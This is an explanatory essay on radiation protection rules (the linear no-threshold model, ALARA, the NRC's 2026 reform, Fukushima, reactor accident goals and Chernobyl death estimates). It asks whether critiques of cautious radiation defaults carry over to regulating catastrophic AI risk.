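# Diffuse harms and catastrophic risks: does the case against cautious radiation rules apply to AI?

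## How radiation rules treat small doses, and why AI is compared with them

A precautionary default is a cautious assumption or rule that applies until evidence justifies relaxing it. Regulators adopt one when they have to decide before scientists know how dangerous something is. A well-known and unusually numerical example is the set of rules that protect people from ionising radiation, the kind energetic enough to damage DNA. The rules are based on the assumption that every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Critics of nuclear regulation regard this as an expensive mistake, and some writers on AI policy have concluded that cautious defaults for AI would be a mistake too. Others reply that caution is worth far more against AI's gravest danger, which is a single irreversible catastrophe.

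Radiation doses come in sieverts (Sv), a unit that adjusts the energy the body absorbs for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. American regulators use the rem: 1 sievert is 100 rem, so 1 millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem. The average person in the United States receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources, and a flight from coast to coast adds 0.035 mSv, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

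### Tissue damage and cancer

Most national radiation rules follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928. Its current general advice, *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, separates two kinds of harm.

Tissue effects, such as skin burns, appear only when radiation has killed or disabled enough cells for the tissue to malfunction. They therefore have a threshold dose, above which the injury worsens as the dose rises. The ICRP judges that no tissue suffers clinically relevant impairment at doses up to about 100 milligray (the gray measures absorbed energy, and for X-rays over the whole body 100 milligray corresponds to 100 mSv). *ICRP Statement on Tissue Reactions* (Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues, 2012) defines the threshold, by practical convention, as the dose at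 which 1% of people show the injury. A regulator who sets a limit safely below that dose can expect to prevent the harm.

Cancer, by contrast, can start from damage to the DNA of a single cell, and a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe. Specialists call such effects stochastic, meaning that they occur by chance. Some researchers now suspect that cataracts, long classified as a tissue effect, are stochastic too.

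### The linear no-threshold model

For stochastic effects regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which fits on one line:

**added risk = slope × dose**

Radiation rules treat added risk as proportional to dose, so any dose above zero adds some risk. For fatal cancer, the ICRP recommends an estimate of about 5% added risk per sievert.

Much of the evidence for that slope comes from far larger doses than most people ever receive. Since 1950, researchers have followed survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. At doses above roughly 100 milligray, their risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose. At lower doses, ordinary variation in cancer rates and small biases in the data increasingly hide any effect. Regulators extend the line through these lower doses to zero. They also make it less steep, because experiments on animals and cells suggest that radiation does less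 harm when the body receives it slowly. The ICRP therefore divides the risk by two, a figure it describes as a broad judgement, while a committee of the US National Academies preferred 1.5.

So the straight line has been observed at high doses and is assumed to continue at low ones. The ICRP considers LNT scientifically plausible and "prudent", in keeping with the precautionary principle, but doubts that anyone will ever verify it unambiguously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar view when it last overhauled its standards, in 1991. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the agency proposed in 2026, recounts that it adopted LNT "as a policy matter" because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. LNT is therefore a precautionary default, and the burden of proof fell on the petitioners who asked the agency in 2015 to abandon it, partly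 on the theory that low doses are good for people. The agency turned them down in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence.

### Five deaths that nobody could find

Because the model is linear, doses to different people can be added together to give a collective dose, measured in person-sieverts. Suppose a facility gives each of a million people 0.1 mSv, about as much as three coast-to-coast flights.

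- The added risk to each person is 0.0001 Sv × 5% per Sv, or 1 in 200,000.
- The collective dose is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 Sv, or 100 person-sieverts.
- The predicted number of deaths is 100 × 0.05, or 5.

No study could detect those five. About 20% of Americans die of cancer, so about 200,000 of the million would die of it anyway. Even if every person's risk were known exactly, chance alone would typically move that total by about 400 in either direction (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.8). A doctor examining one of the five could not tell that radiation caused the cancer.

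The ICRP warns against using collective dose in this way. It designed the quantity for comparing protective measures, such as two ways of organising a repair job in a reactor building, and it describes calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations as "not reasonable". The uncertainty range at such doses includes zero deaths. The figure of five is best read as the result of taking LNT literally, as political arguments tend to do.

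The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk coefficient, 5 in 10,000 per rem, is the ICRP's 5% per sievert in other units. The agency estimates that a lifetime at the public limit of 100 millirem (1 mSv) a year would raise the average risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. The ICRP's slope gives the same increase, since 70 years at 1 mSv a year adds up to 0.07 Sv, and 0.07 Sv × 5% per Sv is 0.35%. This agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence for the slope.

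### Dose limits and ALARA

Regulation would be easy if there were a threshold below which any dose was safe. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes there is none, so a dose limit marks the most risk that a regulator will accept, and doses below the limit still carry some risk.

In the United States, the rules have two layers. Dose limits set the maximum, and operators must keep exposure below it "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), as McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The limits are 1 mSv a year for members of the public and 50 mSv for workers. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, describe LNT and ALARA as the two pillars of American radiation protection. ALARA follows from LNT, because if every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some value.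 The ALARA objective can be far below the limit. For radioactive wastewater from power plants, Pappas notes, it is 3 millirem a year, against a public limit of 100 millirem (1 mSv).

The lower layer matters even more for workers. Their limit of 50 mSv a year is tolerable largely because hardly anyone is supposed to come near it. Someone who received the full 50 mSv every year for forty years would accumulate 2 Sv. At 5% per sievert, that adds about ten percentage points to the risk of dying of cancer, or 100 deaths per 1,000 such workers. The US agency for workplace safety treats one death per 1,000 as a significant risk.

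The word "reasonably" is meant to limit how far operators must go in reducing doses. One way to set the stopping point is to put a price on dose. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The 100 person-sieverts in the earlier example equal 10,000 person-rem, so by this standard preventing them would be worth up to $52 million, or roughly $10 million per predicted death. A filter that prevented this dose would be justified at $20 million but not at $200 million. People disagree about whether operators and inspectors stop there in practice. The agency now wants to drop ALARA but keep the dose limits. This change was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in late August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety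 rule*.

### Weak and strong precaution

Radiation protection is one application of the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto (2025) arranges the main ones by strictness in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*.

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. It does not settle who must prove what.

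The strong version comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, does not mention cost, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Kaivanto also describes a "super-strong" version, which forbids an activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Under LNT, no use of radiation, including hospital X-rays, could meet that standard.

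The radiation rules lean towards the Wingspread text on evidence, since anyone who believes there is a safe dose has to prove it. They are much closer to the Rio text on action, since they let people use radiation within limits and accept cost as a legitimate reason to stop reducing doses. Anyone who argues that radiation rules show precaution to be wasteful therefore has to specify whether they mean the assumption about risk or the effort that regulators demand because of it.

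### From radiation to AI

Nuclear power entered the debate on AI as an example of the harm caution can do. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) opposes a precautionary default for AI and cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who holds that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and other technologies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, had already objected that AI policies too focused on hypothetical worst cases would slow innovation and adoption (ITIF 2019). The link to small doses comes from critics of nuclear regulation. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* blames ALARA for making nuclear power unaffordable and traces ALARA to LNT.

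Together, these claims form an argument by analogy. Radiation regulators assumed a harm that nobody had demonstrated at low doses. That assumption gave them a reason to demand ever more protection, and the public lost much of the benefit of a valuable technology. On this view, regulators who assume undemonstrated harms from AI will repeat the error.

Others draw a different lesson from nuclear history. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argued that a single AI disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust and stall innovation (CNAS, 2025). The same commentary warned against heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears. Advocates of early precaution, whose case Kaivanto summarises, argue that by the time scientists are certain of the danger, it may be too late to avoid it.

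This disagreement rests on a difference between two kinds of harm. The five predicted deaths are a diffuse harm, made up of many small and largely independent risks spread over many people, with a fairly predictable total. A catastrophic tail risk is a low or unknown probability of one very large loss that strikes many people together. The two can have the same expected number of deaths. If the same million people faced a single 1-in-200,000 chance of all dying at once, instead of each running a separate 1-in-200,000 risk, the expected number of deaths would still be five.

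| | Diffuse harm | Catastrophic tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected deaths | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that nobody dies | less than 1% | 99.9995% |
| Typical result | between 1 and 10 deaths | no deaths |
| Worst result with a realistic chance of occurring | about 15 deaths | none |
| Worst result possible at odds of 1 in 200,000 | fewer than 20 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |

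A regulator who looks only at expected deaths would spend the same amount on preventing either, and much of the dispute is about whether that is right. The example also overstates what is known about AI, for which nobody has a coefficient comparable to 5% per sievert. It simplifies radiation too, since a reactor accident can expose many people at once.

Even if caution is wasteful for diffuse harms, people disagree about whether it is also wasteful when the feared harm is a single irreversible catastrophe, at the extreme human extinction. Some argue that speculative worst cases are a poor reason to give up concrete benefits, and that nuclear power shows how much a society can lose by doing so. Others argue that a society can usually correct too much caution later but could never correct such a catastrophe, so even a small chance of preventing it justifies sacrifices that would be absurd for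 avoiding a tenth of a millisievert of radiation.

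## Why critics call the radiation default wasteful

The case that radiation rules waste money has four premises:

- The true risk at low doses may be smaller than the linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes, or zero.
- Even if LNT is right, the harm is small and has an upper limit.
- Operators and inspectors keep pushing doses down with no point at which to stop.
- Caution does harm of its own.

Each needs its own evidence, and a person can accept some without the others, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now does. In July 2026 it proposed to keep LNT but abolish ALARA, the duty to reduce doses below the legal limits. It regards LNT as the best available model but thinks operators have taken it too far.

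### Whether low doses are less harmful than assumed

The bomb survivors whose data set the LNT slope received their doses almost instantly. Nuclear workers and people who live near reactors receive small doses over decades, which gives their cells time to repair broken DNA. In its proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes cells' response to low doses as complex and probably adaptive. Steven Biegalski, who chairs the nuclear engineering programme at Georgia Tech, goes further in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), saying he sees "really no evidence" of ill health at the current dose limits. His claim is easier to defend for the public than for workers. A worker who received the limit of 50 mSv a year for ten years would accumulate 500 mSv, well inside the range where bomb survivors show a clear excess of cancer.

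Some critics believe that low doses are good for people, a theory called hormesis. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to double the limit for workers to 100 mSv a year and give the public the same limit. If hormesis is real, that change would be harmless or even healthy. Under LNT, someone who received 100 mSv a year for 70 years would accumulate 7 Sv, and their risk of dying of cancer would rise by about 35 percentage points.

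The evidence for hormesis in human populations is weak. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018) describes studies that found less cancer in regions with high natural radiation. Many of those regions lie at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. The same review covers Misasa, a Japanese spa town with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. An early study found unusually low cancer mortality there. Six years later, researchers divided the residents into two groups by the amount of radon in their homes and found no difference between the groups.

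A threshold below which radiation has no effect would be a more modest departure from LNT. The NRC looked for a threshold but decided it could not defend any particular figure. Its staff had argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses or a single track of radiation could not do damage. The agency also cites a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of a worker's legal annual limit.

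### The evidence from nuclear workers

Nuclear workers offer a more direct test than bomb survivors, because they accumulate doses slowly and wear dosimeters that record them. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) pools workers' records from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. An early analysis covered 308,297 people, according to *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*. The analysis found that the death rate from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) rose by 47% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 18% to 79%.

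Richardson and colleagues (2023) updated the study in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation*. They followed 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers, and found that the death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray (27% to 77%). Very few workers receive close to a gray. For someone with a career total of 20 milligray, the estimate implies a death rate from solid cancer about 1% higher than with no exposure.

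The researchers repeated the analysis using only cumulative doses below 100 milligray to see whether the effect faded at low doses. The slope roughly doubled, though with a wider margin of error, whereas a threshold in that range should have made it shallower. Leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly, so differences in smoking are unlikely to explain it.

If a dose of one gray raises the 20% baseline risk of dying of cancer by 52%, it adds about 10 percentage points, or twice the ICRP's 5% per sievert, the slope that regulators use. The lower end of the confidence interval, 27%, gives about 5 points. This conversion is rough because it ignores the age at which people receive their doses and the chance that they die of something else first, so it cannot show that the official slope is too low. But it is evidence against the view that the slope greatly exaggerates the risk to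 workers.

Other studies have found similar results. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 British radiation workers for an average of 32 years. Deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert (6% to 53%), which converts to between 5 and 6 percentage points. Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so the evidence is only partly independent. Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure*, compared the INWORKS cohort with the bomb survivors and found similar slopes for solid cancer. If slow exposure were much safer than sudden exposure, the workers' slope should have been clearly shallower.

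The worker studies cannot measure the risk at doses as low as a tenth of a millisievert, and the shape of the dose-response curve below 100 milligray is still an open question, as *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* acknowledges. The risk from trivial doses to the public may therefore be zero, but there is now substantial evidence against zero risk at the doses workers build up over a career.

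Several defenders of LNT say that politics is driving attacks on the model. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, defended it in its 2025 report *Fission for Algorithms*, which opposes weakening nuclear regulation to supply AI with electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for changing how the NRC uses LNT or ALARA. The NRC now largely agrees with them on the model itself, saying that no alternative has enough scientific consensus behind it to serve as a basis for regulation.

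### How large the harm could be if LNT is right

Critics can concede all of this and still argue that the harm is too small to justify the effort. The NRC's figures for radioactive releases into the air support this argument. The US Environmental Protection Agency studied emissions from 412 licensed facilities and found that most gave their neighbours no more than 1 millirem (0.01 mSv) a year, and none gave more than 10. Under LNT, 70 years at 1 millirem a year adds a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 29,000. The same agency put the lifetime risk from natural background radiation, including radon, at about 1 in 100.

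The NRC wants to raise the level at which releases into the air trigger extra duties from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Someone exposed at the new level for 70 years would have an added risk of dying of cancer of about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 2,900 at the old one. If a million people lived at the new level instead of the old, LNT would predict about 525 more deaths over those 70 years, among roughly 200,000 cancer deaths. In practice the number would be far lower, because operators calculate the dose for an imaginary neighbour who eats, drinks and breathes more of the releases than real people do.

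The harm also has an upper limit, because regulators cap the dose and decades of data constrain the slope. Suppose the true slope is twice the official one, as the rough conversion from INWORKS would suggest. A lifetime at the public limit of 1 mSv a year would then add 0.7 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, instead of 0.35. That would be a serious error, but it could not make routine releases catastrophic. Accidents are a separate matter, since a damaged reactor can expose people to doses above the limit.

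### What a person-rem is worth, and what plants pay

Whether dose reduction has gone too far depends on how much it is worth. The NRC derives its $5,200 per person-rem from the slope of the LNT line and the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, which is then the value of a statistical life. In *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022), the NRC used that figure and the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the slope:

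**$9.0 million per death × 0.00058 deaths per person-rem = $5,220 per person-rem**

The agency rounds this to $5,200. With the ICRP's slightly lower slope of 0.0005 the answer would be $4,500.

In 1975 the agency's commissioners found published estimates of the figure ranging from $10 to $980 and settled on $1,000 as an interim value. In 1995 the agency multiplied a $3 million value of life by a steeper slope and rounded the result to $2,000. Most of the increase since then comes from a higher value of life.

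The formula's price is proportional to the slope, so any doubt about the slope is also doubt about the price. Avoiding a person-rem is worth nothing if low doses are harmless, and more than $9,000 if the rough conversion from INWORKS is right. Critics who call a particular expense wasteful therefore often assume that the true risk is lower than the slope implies, even when they present their complaint as about costs.

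The NRC reports, without giving amounts, that American plants differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and that their benchmarks are generally well above its own value. The French national utility, Électricité de France, has used values equivalent to about €6,500 per person-rem for workers who receive between 1 and 10 mSv a year, rising to €18,000 for those who receive between 16 and 20. Unlike a single price, this scale accounts for fairness by allotting more money to protect the workers who already carry the most risk.

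A hypothetical plant that spends $1 million on shielding to avoid 50 person-rem pays $20,000 per person-rem. Using the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of deaths per person-rem, that comes to about $34 million per death prevented, nearly four times the value of life in the NRC's formula. If a second plant turns down a measure that costs $4,000 per person-rem, the two plants together could prevent more deaths for less money. Such variation in what plants spend per person-rem is therefore a sign of waste, even to someone who accepts LNT and would put a higher price on life.

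### Why operators do not stop

Formally, ALARA has always limited how far operators must go to reduce doses. When it rejected the 2015 petitions, the NRC said that operators comply by taking reasonable measures, and need not reach the lowest possible dose or use every available method. In its 2026 proposal, the agency says that this is still the rule but that practice no longer follows it. Operators who fear enforcement come to expect that they must adopt any available means of reducing dose, whatever it costs. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has made the same complaint.

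Some specialists who value ALARA accept part of this criticism. Amir Bahadori, a radiation safety specialist at Kansas State University, approves of the principle but thinks people have "consistently misinterpreted" it, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The premise is therefore plausible, but the public evidence for it comes mostly from the NRC's own experience and industry testimony. A list of what each plant pays per person-rem would be much stronger evidence.

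### When caution does the harm: Fukushima

Japan provides evidence that protective measures can kill. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the government ordered people to leave the surrounding area. *Loss of life after evacuation* (Tanigawa et al., 2012) reported that more than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the evacuation, many of them from interrupted care. Japanese authorities have since recognised more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, meaning deaths from the strain and hardship that followed the disaster rather than from injuries or drowning.

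Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012), in *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident*, used LNT to estimate how many radiation deaths the evacuation had prevented.

| Fukushima evacuation | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Radiation deaths avoided, best estimate | 28 |
| Radiation deaths avoided, range | 3 to 245 |
| Deaths attributed to the evacuation, early count | about 600 |
| Disaster-related deaths in the prefecture, later count | more than 2,300 |

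Even the highest estimate of deaths avoided is well below the early count of deaths caused. But that count includes people whom the earthquake and tsunami drove from their homes, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of those deaths. Many of the dead were also old and frail, so the comparison would be less lopsided if it measured years of life lost instead of deaths.

LNT did not require this outcome. The government later used 20 mSv a year as its criterion for evacuating areas beyond the original zone. At 5% per sievert, a year at that dose adds a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone who took LNT literally could have weighed that risk against the danger of moving a frail patient, and might well have left the patient in place. The failure came from counting the harm from radiation and neglecting the harm from evacuation. Officials also had to act before they knew how much more radioactivity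 would escape, and in the first days a far larger release seemed possible. The long displacement that followed is harder to excuse by that uncertainty.

Critics of ALARA also point to a slower harm. The NRC argues that excessive caution "may very well" do society more harm than the low doses it prevents, by discouraging the use of nuclear technology, but it does not estimate that harm. The harm from the Fukushima evacuation cannot serve as an estimate, because evacuating people in an emergency is different from routinely controlling doses in a working plant.

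### The reform of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The order instructed the agency to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which nobody would have to reduce exposure further. It said that the models "lack sound scientific basis" and produce irrational results, such as requiring plants to protect people against radiation below natural levels. That example is weaker than it looks, because under LNT an extra millirem does the same harm whatever the natural background, so what matters is how much it costs to avoid.

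The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and laboratories, acted first. According to Zhang, the department rewrote its regulations in 2025 without a public rulemaking. Joslin and colleagues report that in January 2026 it dropped ALARA from its radiation protection system without a direct replacement, citing "economic and operational burdens". A report from Idaho National Laboratory, one of the department's laboratories, had already recommended dropping ALARA and raising the dose limits.

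The NRC took longer and changed less. It had planned to publish its proposal on 30 April 2026, postponed it several times, and released it on 1 July. The proposal keeps the linear model, because the agency found insufficient evidence to refute it, and rejects determinate limits for cancer because no one has established a safe dose. It keeps the standard dose limits too, but would let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases. ALARA would disappear from the regulations, and a "graded approach" would take its place, with duties that increase as workers' expected doses rise:

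- Above 1 mSv a year, operators must train the worker.
- Above 5 mSv a year, they must monitor the worker's individual dose.
- Above 50 mSv a year, the normal limit, they must use a special procedure. A new version of it would allow up to twice the limit in one year if the five-year average stays below the limit.

The first two duties already exist. The main change is to what operators must do between those levels. Under the planned guidance, an operator could decline a protective measure that costs more than a reasonable amount per person-rem (the example given is $5,200). The operator would not need to analyse doses to the public below 0.25 mSv a year, a quarter of the limit.

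With a price attached, the graded approach looks much like ALARA as originally intended. The NRC presents the change as a return to that original purpose and maintains that it still satisfies international standards that include the ALARA principle. The difference is that an inspector could no longer fault an operator for doing only what the calculation requires. Nicole Martinez, a radiation safety specialist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports the graded approach but suspects that it may bring "a different type of subjectivity". She also objects to extending annual limits without considering lifetime dose, which is what matters under LNT.

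The agency took comments until 31 August and, according to McDermott, expected to finish within months. By early December 2026 it had not issued a final radiation rule, but it had continued with other parts of the same programme. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes one of them, a rule narrowing the work of the agency's independent safety committee.

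### What savings of $9.53 million mean

The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the agency itself $704,000. American reactors generate close to 800 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the industry would save little more than one cent per megawatt-hour, roughly the amount of electricity a household uses in a month. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that the changes could bring "meaningful" cost reductions. Bahadori calls the savings "quite small" and warns that they could vanish if workers demanded higher pay for accepting more risk.

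A small increase in radiation dose would cancel the industry's savings. At the agency's own price of $5,200 per person-rem, ignoring inflation since 2014, it would take an additional 1,830 person-rem a year. Under the formula behind that price, this dose would cause about one death a year.

The estimate is a problem for the view that ALARA made nuclear power unaffordable. It comes from an agency under presidential orders to find unnecessary burdens, and it concerns the rule that critics blame most. But it measures only the saving from one reform, and that reform cannot recover most of the costs of past caution. Operators of existing plants have already paid for shielding and could legally keep their current programmes. The NRC's chairman expects no major changes at those plants, though he expects companies with new designs to move faster. The agency also says it could not quantify every saving,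 and savings from cheaper designs for reactors not yet built would be especially hard to estimate.

The figure is therefore good evidence that today's operators would save little by abandoning ALARA. It does not show whether decades of cautious regulation made new plants more expensive to build. Critics who make that larger claim need to support it with construction costs and separate the effect of ALARA from the effects of accident rules, delays and poor management. Until they do, the evidence better supports the claim that operators overspent on particular measures than the claim that LNT deprived society of the benefits of nuclear power.

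### Which premises need the harm to be small, bounded and spread out

The four premises differ in how far they apply beyond radiation:

- **The true risk may be smaller than assumed.** This can hold for any risk that nobody has measured well. It is reassuring for radiation because the data also limit how much larger the risk could be. Where no such limit exists, the same uncertainty is a reason for worry as well as for comfort.
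- **The harm is small and bounded even if the cautious assumption is right.** This depends entirely on the kind of harm. It holds for routine doses because regulators cap each person's exposure and the resulting cancers are largely independent of one another. It fails for any risk that could kill a large population at once.
- **Risk reduction has no stopping point.** This can happen with any risk, since a duty to keep reducing danger without regard to cost will eventually waste money. The NRC's remedy travels less well. A fixed price per person-rem works because each person-rem adds about the same expected harm, and because someone has estimated the slope.
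- **Caution does harm of its own.** This holds for any risk, because every precaution uses resources or gives up benefits. Whether the harm outweighs the protection depends on the size of the loss avoided. At Fukushima, critics could compare the two because LNT supplied an estimate of the deaths that evacuation had prevented.

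## Reactor accidents and everyday AI harms: where the contrast breaks down

Routine radiation doses do at most a small, bounded harm, but reactors can also melt down. AI already does small harms to many people, and it may also cause a catastrophe later. Each technology therefore carries both diffuse and catastrophic risks, and its regulators have written separate rules for the two.

### How regulators limit reactor accidents

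ALARA concerns the doses that people receive while a plant runs normally. For accidents, the main question is how often they may happen.

Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the probability of a severe accident at an American power reactor. Regulators imagined a bad accident, made pessimistic assumptions about it and required plants to withstand it. In a government study published that year, analysts listed the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. They estimated how often each event would occur and how often each safety system would then fail, and multiplied the figures to get a yearly frequency.

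After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety pressed for numerical goals. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts how the commissioners adopted them in 1986. The policy has two numerical objectives, both tied to risks that people already run:

- For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
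- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

In *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) translate these percentages into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Over 70 years, the cancer objective allows an added risk of about 1 in 7,000. Under LNT, a lifetime at the public dose limit adds 25 times that risk.

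An early version of the agency's goals held that the risks to society should be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), but the commissioners deleted the phrase in 1983. The rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026 also treats accidents separately. It would remove ALARA and apply a fixed criterion of 10 rem (100 mSv) to the calculated consequences of the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand.

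Estimating deaths requires a model of weather, evacuation and health effects, so engineers usually work with two simpler measures. One is the yearly frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to fail. The other is the frequency of a large release of radioactive material. In 1990 the American commissioners endorsed 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for core damage. They had left that figure out of the 1986 policy, which has not changed since.

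The 1986 policy suggested a frequency below 1 in a million for large releases, but the agency's staff gave up trying to define "large" in 1993 because they found that any definition would be far stricter than the health objectives. The agency later adopted a guideline of 1 in 100,000 for releases that are both large and early, meaning they could kill people nearby before an evacuation took effect.

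| Country | Core damage, per reactor per year | Large release, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (early releases only) |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| China, existing plants | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| China, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Netherlands | 1 in 1,000,000 | "practically eliminated" (new plants, early releases) |

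The figures, from the survey by Gordon and colleagues, are less comparable than they look. Some are legal limits and others are targets. Japan and Finland define a large release as anything above 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive isotope, while other countries use different definitions. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

A frequency per reactor also doesn't measure the risk across a whole country. If each of roughly 95 American reactors only just met the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the fleet would be about 1% a year, or nearly one in three over forty years. Quadrupling nuclear capacity with reactors of the same size and safety would quadruple the yearly chance. Reactors also don't always fail independently. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to three meltdowns, and regulators have since been working out how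 to set goals for a whole site instead of a single reactor.

The worldwide record is worse than the American benchmark. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had five well-known core-damage accidents (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Five accidents are too few for a precise rate, and most of those reactor-years come from older designs, but the record is a reason to treat calculated frequencies with care.

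The 1983 version of the goals excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the agency had no basis for measuring those risks. The commissioners still intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low.

Critics of ALARA seldom direct their argument at these accident goals, and some writers on AI cite the goals as a reason for more caution. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) compares the limits for reactors with those for dams, bridges and aircraft. Under American guidance on aircraft design, for example, catastrophic failures should occur less than once per billion flight-hours. He concludes that many people tolerate probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that engineers accept for a few deaths. The comparison shows that attitudes are inconsistent, but it does not provide a limit that an AI regulator could enforce.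 Engineers estimate the frequency of reactor accidents from a model of known parts and recorded failures, and nobody has a comparable model for a catastrophe caused by AI.

### How many people Chernobyl killed

The linear no-threshold model also matters to accident policy, because it affects how large an accident looks. Estimates of cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster differ widely, and much of the difference comes from which groups of people the researchers counted.

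The lowest well-known estimate of Chernobyl's death toll is 4,000. It covers 600,000 cleanup workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated places. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), a briefing from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, lists it alongside estimates for about 6 million people in all the contaminated areas and for 570 million people across Europe. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, extends the count to the rest of the northern hemisphere. She was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that defends LNT.

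| People counted | Average dose | Published estimate of cancer deaths | Deaths at 5% per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 most exposed | 66 mSv | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| About 6 million, including other contaminated areas | 14 mSv | 9,000 | 4,200 |
| 570 million in Europe | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| Northern hemisphere | not given | 27,000 | 23,000 |

The last column multiplies each group's collective dose by the ICRP's slope, because the published estimates use different slopes. The two smaller estimates date from 1996 and imply about 10% per sievert, while the later ones imply a little under 6%. With one slope throughout, the total rises nearly twelvefold as the count widens from the most exposed people to the whole hemisphere. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% range for Europe of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths.

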